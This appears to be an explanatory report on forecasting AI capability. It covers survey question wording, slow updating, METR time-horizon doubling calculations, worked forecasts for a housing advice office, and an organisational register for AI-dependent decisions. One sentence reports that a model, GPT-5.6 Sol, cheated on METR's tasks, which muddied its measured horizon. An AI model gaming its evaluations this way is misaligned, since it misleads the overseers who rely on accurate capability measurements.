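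Forecasters of technical measures have the advantage of an existing trend to extend. Planned Obsolescence predicts a top ECI score of 169 for the end of 2026, almost exactly the previous record of 154 plus a year's growth at the recent rate. By mid-November the top score had already reached 174, though that score is on Epoch's revised scale.

### What the questions asked

Some of the best-known numbers in this field don't mean what readers assume. The panel's first report stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Readers objected because the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

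An expected share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, but the first is sure that "rapid" will not win a majority and the second gives it a 23% chance. Even a unanimous vote would show only that "rapid" was the closest of three descriptions, not that AI had cured cancer. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the report to give the 23% as an expected share of panellists.

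A later question from the Forecasting Research Institute avoids the first of these problems. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave a probability of 80%, and the median year, if it happens, was 2050. The 80% is a real probability, but of panellists agreeing that AGI exists rather than of AGI existing.

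Whether a forecast has come true can also depend on its exact wording, which someone reading only the headlines might miss. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because the models had already been released.

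The wording of a question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks half of them for the year by which the chance will reach certain levels, such as 50%, and the other half for the chance by certain years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that in 2023 the first wording put the 50% date 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The 50% date was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

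Summaries of forecasts can also mislead. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, objected to the panel's account of when superforecasters expect AI to beat ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that "bullish" was the wrong word and that the full report is more nuanced. The company has a stake in human forecasting, but its advice to read beyond the summary is sound.

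### Whether forecasters change their minds too slowly

The panel's participants have twice predicted AI's effect on society by 2040, with nine months between the forecasts. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks credit cards as a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity as one of the century (8) and agriculture as one of the millennium (9). The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 and spring 2026. The second forecast was within one point of the first for 74% of them, more than a point higher for 15% and more than a point lower for 11%. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

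These small changes don't necessarily show anchoring, even though AI had improved a great deal in those nine months, because one point is a wide margin on this scale. Suppose an expert expects level 8.5 if AI capability advances rapidly and 7.5 if it advances slowly, and thinks the two equally likely. Their forecast is 8.0. If the year's news convinces them that rapid progress is 70% likely, their forecast rises to 8.2. That rise equals the experts' average shift, and it reflects a substantial change of mind. Even if the expert went from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise by exactly one point, so they could never be among the 15%.

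The figures in that example are invented, but they show that the 74% is weak evidence of anchoring. Also, only unexpected progress should change a forecast, so a panellist who had foreseen the improvements of 2025 would have been right to leave theirs unchanged.

Panellists may also have good reasons to think that better AI will change society less than its test scores suggest. In the latest published survey, from June and July 2026, they made forecasts for both slow and rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in both cases, most groups expected average global life satisfaction to rise only from 5.4 to about 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10 by 2040. Many doubted that new AI-discovered treatments would soon be a key factor in reducing deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria, because poverty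 and weak health systems would remain.

However, the same survey shows that panellists think capability matters. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently. The median expert also expects the three diseases to cause 500,000 deaths that year if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Anyone who believes this and learns that AI is advancing faster than they thought should raise their forecast of its impact by some amount. The survey can't show whether 0.2 points was enough.

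A better way to test for slow updating is to examine several revisions in a row. A forecaster who has taken full account of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Anyone who expects to be more optimistic in six months already has a reason to be more optimistic today. Forecasters who react too little tend to revise in the same direction several times, as later results keep confirming the evidence they discounted.

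The AI Impacts surveys partly fit that pattern. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. But two revisions in the same direction could easily be chance, and the 13-year jump in one year could be an overreaction to a single product. Different researchers answered each time, so the surveys can't show whether any individual changed their mind. The answers about narrower tasks fit the pattern less well. Grace and colleagues found that researchers now gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, and earlier dates for only three.

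Other forecasts have moved in opposite directions. On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a fixed set of tests, moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its median dates earlier, two months after its staff had found progress slower than in *AI 2027*. The revision is consistent with that finding because a forecaster's median can be later than the scenario they choose to write about.

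Dates are also an awkward measure of opinion, because they can change when the opinion hasn't. Someone who always gives an event a 10% chance of happening in the coming year has a median date between six and seven years away. If the event hasn't happened a year later, the median is still six to seven years away, so the date is a year later even though the person is no less confident. By the same reasoning, the researchers' move from 2061 to 2060 was larger than it looks, because the event was 45 years away for those who answered in 2016 and about 37 for those who answered in 2022.

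Some forecasters have changed their minds quickly. In 2025 the forecaster behind the newsletter Telling the Future wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he considered them close to the best humans. He works with a company that builds AI forecasting systems, which gives him an interest in the new view but also regular contact with current models. By the time that article appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time.

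The evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI capability is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are slow to change their opinions. An expert who updates promptly will still forecast too low every year if they always expect the trend to fade the next year. The panel is due to run until 2028, so asking the same people the same question again could help distinguish the two explanations. If their average on the impact scale keeps rising by a similar amount each time, they were probably too slow to update in 2026. If it rises and falls unpredictably while their benchmark forecasts stay too low, the more likely problem is that they expect progress to slow down.

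## Making a forecast when capability changes fast

A manager who signs a three-year contract for work that AI may learn to do is relying on a forecast, even if nobody has written it down. Writing it down takes a few minutes and lets people check later how good it was. The housing advice office is a convenient first example because it has already decided what to measure and when.

### Starting from two baselines

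To forecast how its own tool will do next May, the office first defines an outcome that people who disagree about AI would score the same way. One such outcome is that, in the May 2027 round, the tool its advisers then use will pass at least 28 of the original 40 questions under the existing marking rule. "AI will be much better at leases" leaves too much room for argument. The office should also decide what to do if the measure changes. METR changed its set of tasks twice in 2026. It also could not give a firm horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate depended so much on how METR treated the model's cheating (METR, 2026).

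The office then writes down two baseline forecasts for next May. "No change" gives 22 passes, the November result. "The trend continues" gives 30, because the tool gained eight passes between May and November. Two more gains of eight after that would bring the score to 46, above the maximum of 40. Multiplying the odds of passing by the same factor each time avoids this problem. The tool had 14 passes and 26 failures in May, then 22 and 18 in November, so its odds rose by a factor of about 2.3. Another rise of that size gives 29 passes next May, and one more gives 34 or 35.

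Next, the office adjusts the 29 and notes the reason for each adjustment. It might subtract three because luck may have helped in November (the 95% interval for that gain ran from 4 to 36 percentage points), and add one because several failures were near-misses. That gives 27. The office then sets a range that should contain the result eight times out of ten, say 22 to 32. Finally, it schedules the next revision for the day after the May marking or the day the provider replaces the model, whichever comes first.

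A forecaster who starts from a baseline has to justify every departure from it. This is useful because participants in the 2022 tournament, even as a group, did no better than a forecast that continued the trend.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a real forecast made in much the same way. In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon that METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised that to 24 because recent progress might have been faster than the trend. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. Seven weeks later, she thought the forecast was much too low.

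### When an eight-hour task comes within reach

Suppose the best system today succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person one hour. To reach eight-hour tasks, its horizon must go from one hour to two, then four, then eight, which is three doublings. For any other target,

waiting time = log₂(target length ÷ current horizon) × doubling time

The answer depends heavily on which published doubling time you use in the formula. In January, METR (2026) gave three, one each for models released since 2019, 2023 and 2024. Poleg, who charts METR's later results, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, using data up to April. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a similar figure of about four months.

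| Doubling time | Basis | Three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 19 months |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 13 months |
| About 4 months | Later readings in 2026 | 12 months |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 9 months |

The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. Progress was slower before 2024, so a line that starts in 2019 is less steep. A recent starting point captures the current pace better but leaves fewer models to fit the line to, and with very few models the result is mostly noise. In *AGI Progress Journal* in February, akimakimov calculated a doubling time of 45 days from the previous six months alone. At that rate the eight-hour task would be less than five months away.

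The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, largely because of the new tasks. METR's 95% interval for the new doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which means three doublings would take 11 to 16 months.

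Anyone making such a forecast should first look for a newer estimate. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the doubling time is about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that pace, the eight-hour task would be 11 months away.

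The ECI can be used as a rough check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points has corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This makes 45 days look even less plausible, although the check isn't independent because the two measures share many models.

Twelve months is therefore a reasonable central estimate for this example. The estimates range from nine to 19 months depending on the choice of trend, but this is not a probability range, because every calculation assumes that the chosen trend continues.

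### Waiting for reliability

A system that succeeds half the time is useful when someone can check the result quickly. For other work, the 80% horizon matters more, and it is much shorter. On METR's older task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, about 11 times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If that ratio held, a system that had just reached eight hours at 50% would need 3.4 more doublings to reach eight hours at 80%.

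This brings the total in the example to 6.4 doublings. The wait becomes about 26 months at four months per doubling, 19 months at METR's fastest rate and 41 months at its slowest. A manager might reject a two-year contract based on the 12-month estimate but sign it based on the 26-month one, although both estimates come from the same trend.

Other models have had smaller ratios. The o3 and GPT-5 figures below come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts. The 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from the Forecasting Research Institute.

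| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Doublings between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | At least 5.2 | At least 2.4 |

With a ratio of five, the wait for eight hours at 80% would be about 21 months instead of 26.

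METR takes both the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, so the ratio between them depends only on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A few unexpected failures on short tasks or successes on long ones can flatten the curve and raise the ratio. The older task set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 is strong mainly on longer tasks, but with so few of them the large ratio could also be noise. For Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower limit for the 50% horizon, so the true ratio might be well above 5.2. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80% over the years, which suggests that the ratio has no strong tendency to grow or shrink.

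A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, so the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with one recurring eight-hour job may therefore find that AI can do it reliably long before the forecast date, or still can't do it long afterwards.

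### Revising the forecast

A forecaster who can't tell which trend will continue can give each a probability and revise it as results arrive. In the earlier example of a system with a one-hour horizon, the forecaster might give a 30% chance to fast growth (a doubling every four months) and 70% to slow growth (one every seven). They plan to check in a year whether the record horizon is at least 6 hours 40 minutes.

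By then the true horizon would be eight hours under fast growth and about 3 hours 20 minutes under slow growth. But measurements are noisy. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling, the chance of measuring at least 6 hours 40 minutes is 60% under fast growth and 15% under slow growth, which makes such a reading four times as likely under fast growth.

Now imagine 1,000 forecasters in this position. Growth is fast for 300 of them, and 180 of those see the high reading. It is slow for the other 700, and 105 of those see it. Of the 285 who see a high reading, 180 are in the fast world, so the probability of fast growth rises to

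180 / (180 + 105) ≈ 63%

If the reading is below 6 hours 40 minutes, the same calculation gives 120 / (120 + 595), and the probability falls to 17%.

Before the result is known, the forecaster has a 28.5% chance of going up to 63% and a 71.5% chance of going down to 17%. Weighted by those chances, the two revised forecasts average 30%, which is where the forecaster started.

People who react too little lose this balance. Someone who moves only half as far as they should, like the participants with the scripted assistant, would stop at 47% after the high reading. They would then put the chance of another favourable result on a similar check at 36%, when the evidence supports 43%. Favourable results would keep arriving more often than they expected, so a long run of upward revisions suggests that each one was too small. A short run may be luck, because if up and down are equally likely, three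 revisions in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time, and five in a row one time in 16.

One large revision isn't a sign of an earlier mistake. When METR reported in November that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Zvi argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who made major updates had probably made a mistake before. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR had seen results from unreleased models that most forecasters hadn't seen, and the person who went from 30% to 63% made no mistake at either point. Repeated revisions, which the "again" in Cotra's title refers to, are more worrying for a forecaster than the size of any single revision.

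### Why one release should rarely move it far

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy". The jump was therefore weaker evidence of a sharp speed-up in progress than it seemed.

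An interval that wide corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly one doubling. Over two months, fast growth would produce half a doubling and slow growth a little under a third of one, so noise easily hides the difference. A jump of one full doubling is only about 1.1 times as likely under fast growth as under slow growth, so seeing one raises the probability of fast growth from 30% to 33%. Because METR gave both models the same tasks, the comparison may be somewhat more precise than this rough calculation suggests. After a year, fast growth is 1.3 doublings ahead of slow growth, which is why the annual check could change the forecast much more.

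METR added GPT-5.3-Codex to its chart on the same day as Opus 4.6. Akimakimov lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 390 minutes, against 394 for the older GPT-5.2. Someone who had followed only OpenAI's models would have concluded that progress had stopped, while someone who had followed only Anthropic's would have thought it had sped up enormously. Ten articles about either release should count as one observation.

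Cotra revised her forecast substantially after Opus 4.6, to more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She relied partly on evidence other than the 12-hour figure, which she did not take literally. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and agents elsewhere had written programs, such as a compiler, that would take people weeks or months.

### What could slow the trend down

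The trend depends on heavy spending on computing power, electricity and training data, and METR has described the pace of investment as potentially unsustainable. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's investigation at Anthropic found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the following 12 months. METR said it had no confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

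The dating example can also include a slowdown. If the horizon doubles every four months for the first half year, 1.5 of the three doublings happen in that time. If the doubling time then lengthens to eight months, the other 1.5 take a year, so the horizon reaches eight hours in 18 months instead of 12.

Companies or governments might also slow progress deliberately. In autumn 2026, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI had abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and that AI executives were jointly calling for a slowdown. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so users waited only weeks for a stronger model. An industry-wide agreement could cause a longer delay. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,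 for a common measure of how well models predict text, which could support shared limits.

A forecaster has to decide what such a pause would stop. If it stops development for six months, the 12-month estimate becomes 18 months. If it stops only releases, companies can keep improving their models internally, and the public horizon may catch up quickly once the pause ends.

### What could speed it up

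METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on the company's own index has sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae. METR thinks about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI to develop AI, though it is very unsure of that number. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause. Outsiders can't determine the cause because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

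A forecast also depends on whether progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace, or is now faster. Zvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The distinction matters more for distant targets. At the old pace of one doubling every four months, a target three doublings away takes 12 months to reach. A single jump of one doubling cuts the wait to eight months, and a doubled pace cuts it to six. For a target ten doublings away, the jump cuts the wait from 40 months to 36, while the doubled pace cuts it to 20.

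A trend forecast can therefore be too low as well as too high. Using data up to April 2026, one group predicted how long a task models could complete without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and it expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, the follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, put Astra's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Even eight minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

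For the eight-hour task, a forecaster might turn all this into a range as follows.

| What happens | Probability | When the 50% horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up | 15% | Within 8 months |
| Roughly the current pace | 55% | 8 to 16 months |
| Progress slows | 20% | 16 to 30 months |
| It stops, or a long pause begins | 10% | Later than 30 months, or never |

The median is about 13 months, and an 80% range runs from roughly seven months to 30. The probabilities are invented, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. The range is much wider than the nine to 19 months from the published doubling times because it allows for a change in the trend.

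### Where the measurements run out

A forecast is little use if nobody can measure the outcome. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used until November. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the interval for Mythos Preview as 8.5 to 55 hours. The human times are also uncertain, since METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

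An eight-hour forecast was near the top of the range METR could measure. A 100-hour forecast was beyond that range, so it could be checked only if METR wrote new tasks in time. One solution is to forecast the 80% horizon instead. When Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was already at the edge of the range, its 80% horizon was about three hours, a length for which METR had many more tasks.

The November update added much longer tasks, which should help. But as the January change showed, new tasks can alter the trend even when the models stay the same. Anyone whose forecast is based on the old task set should compare it with the new one, using models that METR has tested on both.

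### From software tests to other work

METR's tasks are self-contained software problems that a program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that they involve no other people or AI agents, that they rarely require using a limited resource sparingly, and that mistakes seldom have consequences. METR acknowledges these differences. It also says that its task times are based on a skilled person who is new to the project. Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an experienced employee eight hours might then correspond to an 80-hour task on METR's scale, which adds about 13 months to a forecast at four months per doubling.

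The best check is data from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

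Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that the benchmarks mislead. He estimates that AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure. He also finds that this task length grew far more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than those estimates would predict.

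However, OpenAI's longer tasks had a higher success rate in October than tasks half as long had in March, so the horizon at low success rates more than doubled in seven months, which is fast. Both findings could be true if agents have improved a lot at long tasks but still fail at some short ones. Researchers may also be giving agents a different mix of tasks. OpenAI estimated these figures itself, and they cover too short a period to establish a trend.

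They do provide a better starting point for a forecast about such work. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings. Starting from October 2026, that would take about 20 months at four months per doubling, about 34 months at seven, and longer if Naam is right about the slower growth.

A forecast about work that depends on judgement may have no starting point. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. A forecaster can't project a success rate of zero into the future by counting doublings. They should say that they have no trend to use, give a very wide range and look for easier parts of the job on which systems sometimes succeed.

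### If-then forecasts

A wide range is more useful with conditions attached. The forecaster with two growth rates has already put the probability of fast growth at 63% if the record in a year is at least 6 hours 40 minutes, and at 17% if it is lower. Writing both numbers down in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Conditions can also cover other uncertainties. For example, if the major companies agree to stop training stronger models for six months, the forecast date for the eight-hour task moves six months later.

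The condition should be a result that would change the forecast. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, counting both increased computing power and better algorithms. The median estimate was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

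Then they considered hypothetical test results. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18% and the experts' would stay almost the same, at 20.5%, which would remove most of the disagreement. A better-than-human score on RE-Bench, where research tasks last about a day, would change neither group's forecast much because many participants already expected it. As in the earlier example, that score would be about equally likely under fast and slow growth, so it would barely change the odds. The survey was very small, and some participants may have understood the questions differently, but its method is a quick and easy way for two people who disagree to find a test that would bring them closer.

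### Scoring the result

When the date arrives, the forecaster compares the forecast's error with the errors of the two baselines. If the office's tool passes 26 questions in May, the forecast of 27 was off by one, "no change" by four and "the trend continues" by three. The adjustments helped this time, but a single result is weak evidence that they will help again.

Counting errors in doublings is fairer for a quantity that grows by a percentage, because a forecast of half the true horizon is then as wrong as a forecast of twice the horizon. Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 show why it also matters to wait for the agreed date before scoring a forecast. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, has a reported horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. At four months per doubling, the record could reach 80 hours by the end of December.

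| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Hours | Error if the record is 40 hours | Error if it is 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 3.0 doublings | 4.0 doublings |
| The trend continues | Just under 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Cotra in January | 24 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Cotra in March | 100 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

If the outcome were 40 hours, her January forecast would be the best of the four and the March revision would look like an overreaction, but at 80 hours the revision would be by far the best. METR's change of tasks also complicates the comparison.

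Forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome need a different score, usually the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A forecaster can score ranges by counting how often they contain the result. Eight out of ten 80% ranges should contain it. If six do, that could easily be bad luck, but if only four do, the forecaster should almost certainly make the next ranges wider.

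## How organisations can keep their judgements current

The housing advice office now has two rounds of test results and a forecast for May. Suppose it also has a rule from 2024 that advisers may not use AI to draft letters to tenants. A manager introduced the rule after a chatbot misread a lease, and the staff handbook gives the reason as "AI is not accurate enough for legal work", without naming a model or a date. The office could test AI twice a year and still keep this rule indefinitely, because nobody has the job of checking the rule against the results.

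### How a failed trial becomes a rule

One person can change their mind about AI in an afternoon, but in an organisation someone has to propose the change and someone else has to approve it. Suppose an organisation has banned its advisers from using AI to draft letters. The advisers would be the first to notice that AI had improved at drafting, but they can't use it at work. Their manager could lift the ban but doesn't write the letters. If the manager allows AI and a letter goes wrong, everyone will know whose decision it was, whereas the hours lost to drafting by hand don't appear in any report.

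An organisation that bans AI also stops collecting the evidence that might lead it to lift the ban. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, discuss why people's errors about AI persist even after long experience. One reason is verification bias, where people usually find out whether an AI was right only when they follow its advice. An office that writes every letter without AI never learns which AI drafts would have been good enough to send. Qi and Wang add that performance varies so much between tasks that a user's own experience is a noisy guide, and that new models may arrive faster than people can learn about the old ones. People also tend to think their own case is too unusual for a machine, and an organisation may think the same about its clients.

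Some staff may know more about current AI than they can admit to their managers. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, from the technology trade association techUK, summarises a 2026 review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that warns of "shadow AI", where staff move sensitive data to personal devices to use unapproved tools. An adviser who does this knows how well a current model drafts letters but can't tell the manager without admitting they broke the rules, so the office takes on the security risk of AI without learning from its use.

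### What a wrong belief costs

Qi and Wang built a mathematical model of a worker who sets up projects, lets an AI attempt them and then checks the results. If the AI gets a project right on its own with probability a, and the worker spends time t checking it, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − a) × e^(−t)

The worker has a fixed number of hours, so more checking means fewer projects. They choose the amount of checking that would maximise the number of successful projects if their belief about the AI were correct.

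Suppose the worker has 40 hours a week, each project takes an hour to set up, and an hour of checking will repair 63% of the AI's failures. The AI gets 25% of projects right on its own.

| What the worker believes | Checking per project | Projects attempted | Projects successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right 25% of the time (correct) | 43 minutes | 23.4 | 14.8 |
| The AI is never right | 69 minutes | 18.6 | 14.2 |
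| The AI is right 50% of the time | None | 40 | 10.0 |
| (No AI available) | 69 minutes | 18.6 | 12.7 |

Underestimating the AI by 25 percentage points loses the worker about half a project a week, while overestimating it by the same amount loses them nearly five and leaves them worse off than with no AI at all.

A better AI can reduce output, which is the paradox in the title of Qi and Wang's paper. A worker who expects 29% accuracy from a model that is right 13% of the time still does some checking and completes 13.2 projects. If the company upgrades to a model that is right 25% of the time and the worker now expects 50%, they stop checking and complete ten. Because the company also pays for each use of the AI, it may lose more than the worker does, and it wants more checking than even a well-informed worker would choose. A mildly sceptical workforce can therefore increase profit. Qi and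 Wang conclude that correcting overestimates, for example by publishing failure rates and testing AI on the company's own tasks, helps more reliably than correcting underestimates.

That conclusion applies to an AI of fixed ability. If the AI in the example improves until it is right half the time, a worker who still thinks it is useless completes 15.7 projects a week when 20 are possible. The worker now loses more than four projects a week to that belief, up from about half a project. The worker who used to overestimate the AI would now be right. The model is theoretical and the numbers in the example are invented, but it suggests that an organisation needs to correct both overestimates and underestimates of AI, and to keep checking as AI improves.

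### A register of decisions

An organisation can keep a short register of the decisions that would change if AI turned out to be better or worse than the organisation thinks. Each entry gives the decision, the evidence behind it, the date of that evidence, an expiry date, an owner and the result that would reverse the decision.

The office can find the entries by searching its policies, contracts, budgets and risk assessments for statements about what AI can or can't do. Many won't affect any decision and can be left off the list. The office then rewrites each remaining statement to include a date and a system. For example, "AI is not accurate enough for legal work" becomes "In November 2026, our mid-range tool passed 22 of 40 questions about leases". The new sentence will still be true in five years, and readers will be able to see that it is old.

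The owner arranges the re-test and should be someone who does the work in question. The manager who can change the decision agrees in advance which result would reverse it, because otherwise it would be easy to raise the standard each time AI met it.

A decision's expiry date depends on the kind of claim it is based on. Iacono distinguishes four kinds, and the table shows how they apply to the office.

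| Kind of claim | Example | What makes it go out of date | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| What current AI can do | "The tool passes 22 of 40 questions" | A major new model or a change of harness | 6 months |
| How a product behaves | "The app refuses questions about eviction" | A change to the product, its settings or its rules | 6 months, or when the provider announces a change |
| What kind of errors it makes | "The tool overlooks later amendments" | Hard to predict, since a pattern can outlast a rise in the score | 6 months, with a re-test of a few typical failures |
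| How it affects people | "Advisers in a hurry miss errors in a fluent draft" | Usually slower, but a different tool may change it | 2 years, or when the way of working changes |

The expiry dates are suggestions for this office. Iacono describes his classification as a proposal that nobody has yet validated, and he gives no standard lifetimes. The six-month period matches the office's testing schedule.

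### Three sample entries

In December 2026 the office's register might begin as follows.

| | Ban on AI drafting | Staffing plan | Security assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Advisers write all letters to tenants by hand | Do not replace the adviser who retires in September 2027, because AI will save enough time | Review network security once a year, because only skilled people could break in |
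| Evidence and date | One misread lease, 2024; 22 of 40 questions passed, November 2026 | Forecast of 27 passes in May 2027, made in November 2026; no measurement of time saved | Supplier's risk assessment, October 2025 |
| Expires | 28 February 2027 | 1 June 2027, because recruiting takes three months | Already expired |
| Owner | A senior adviser | The office manager | The trustee responsible for IT |
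| Result that would reverse it | In a trial of 40 letters, advisers who start from AI drafts work faster and send no more errors | Timed cases in April and May show a saving of less than 35 hours a week | An official test in which AI breaks into a defended network without human help |

Comparing the office's decisions shows that two of them conflict. The office bans AI drafting because AI isn't good enough, yet it plans to lose an adviser because it expects AI to become good enough. It can't measure the time saved in April while the ban is in force, so it has to review the ban first.

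Writing down the evidence also shows that the original reason for the ban has become weak. Suppose a letter takes 30 minutes by hand, checking an AI draft takes 10, and a failed draft has to be rewritten from scratch. If drafts pass as often as the tool's answers did in November, a letter takes about 10 + 0.45 × 30 = 23.5 minutes on average. AI would save time at any pass rate above a third. A better reason for the ban is that advisers might miss errors in a convincing draft. The office's tests of the model alone can't show whether they would, so the entry requires a trial with advisers.

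The office also needs to decide what happens when an entry expires before anyone has re-tested it. The ban could continue for a month while the owner explains the delay. But a security assumption should lapse at once, so the office would plan as if it were false.

### Institutions that repeat their tests

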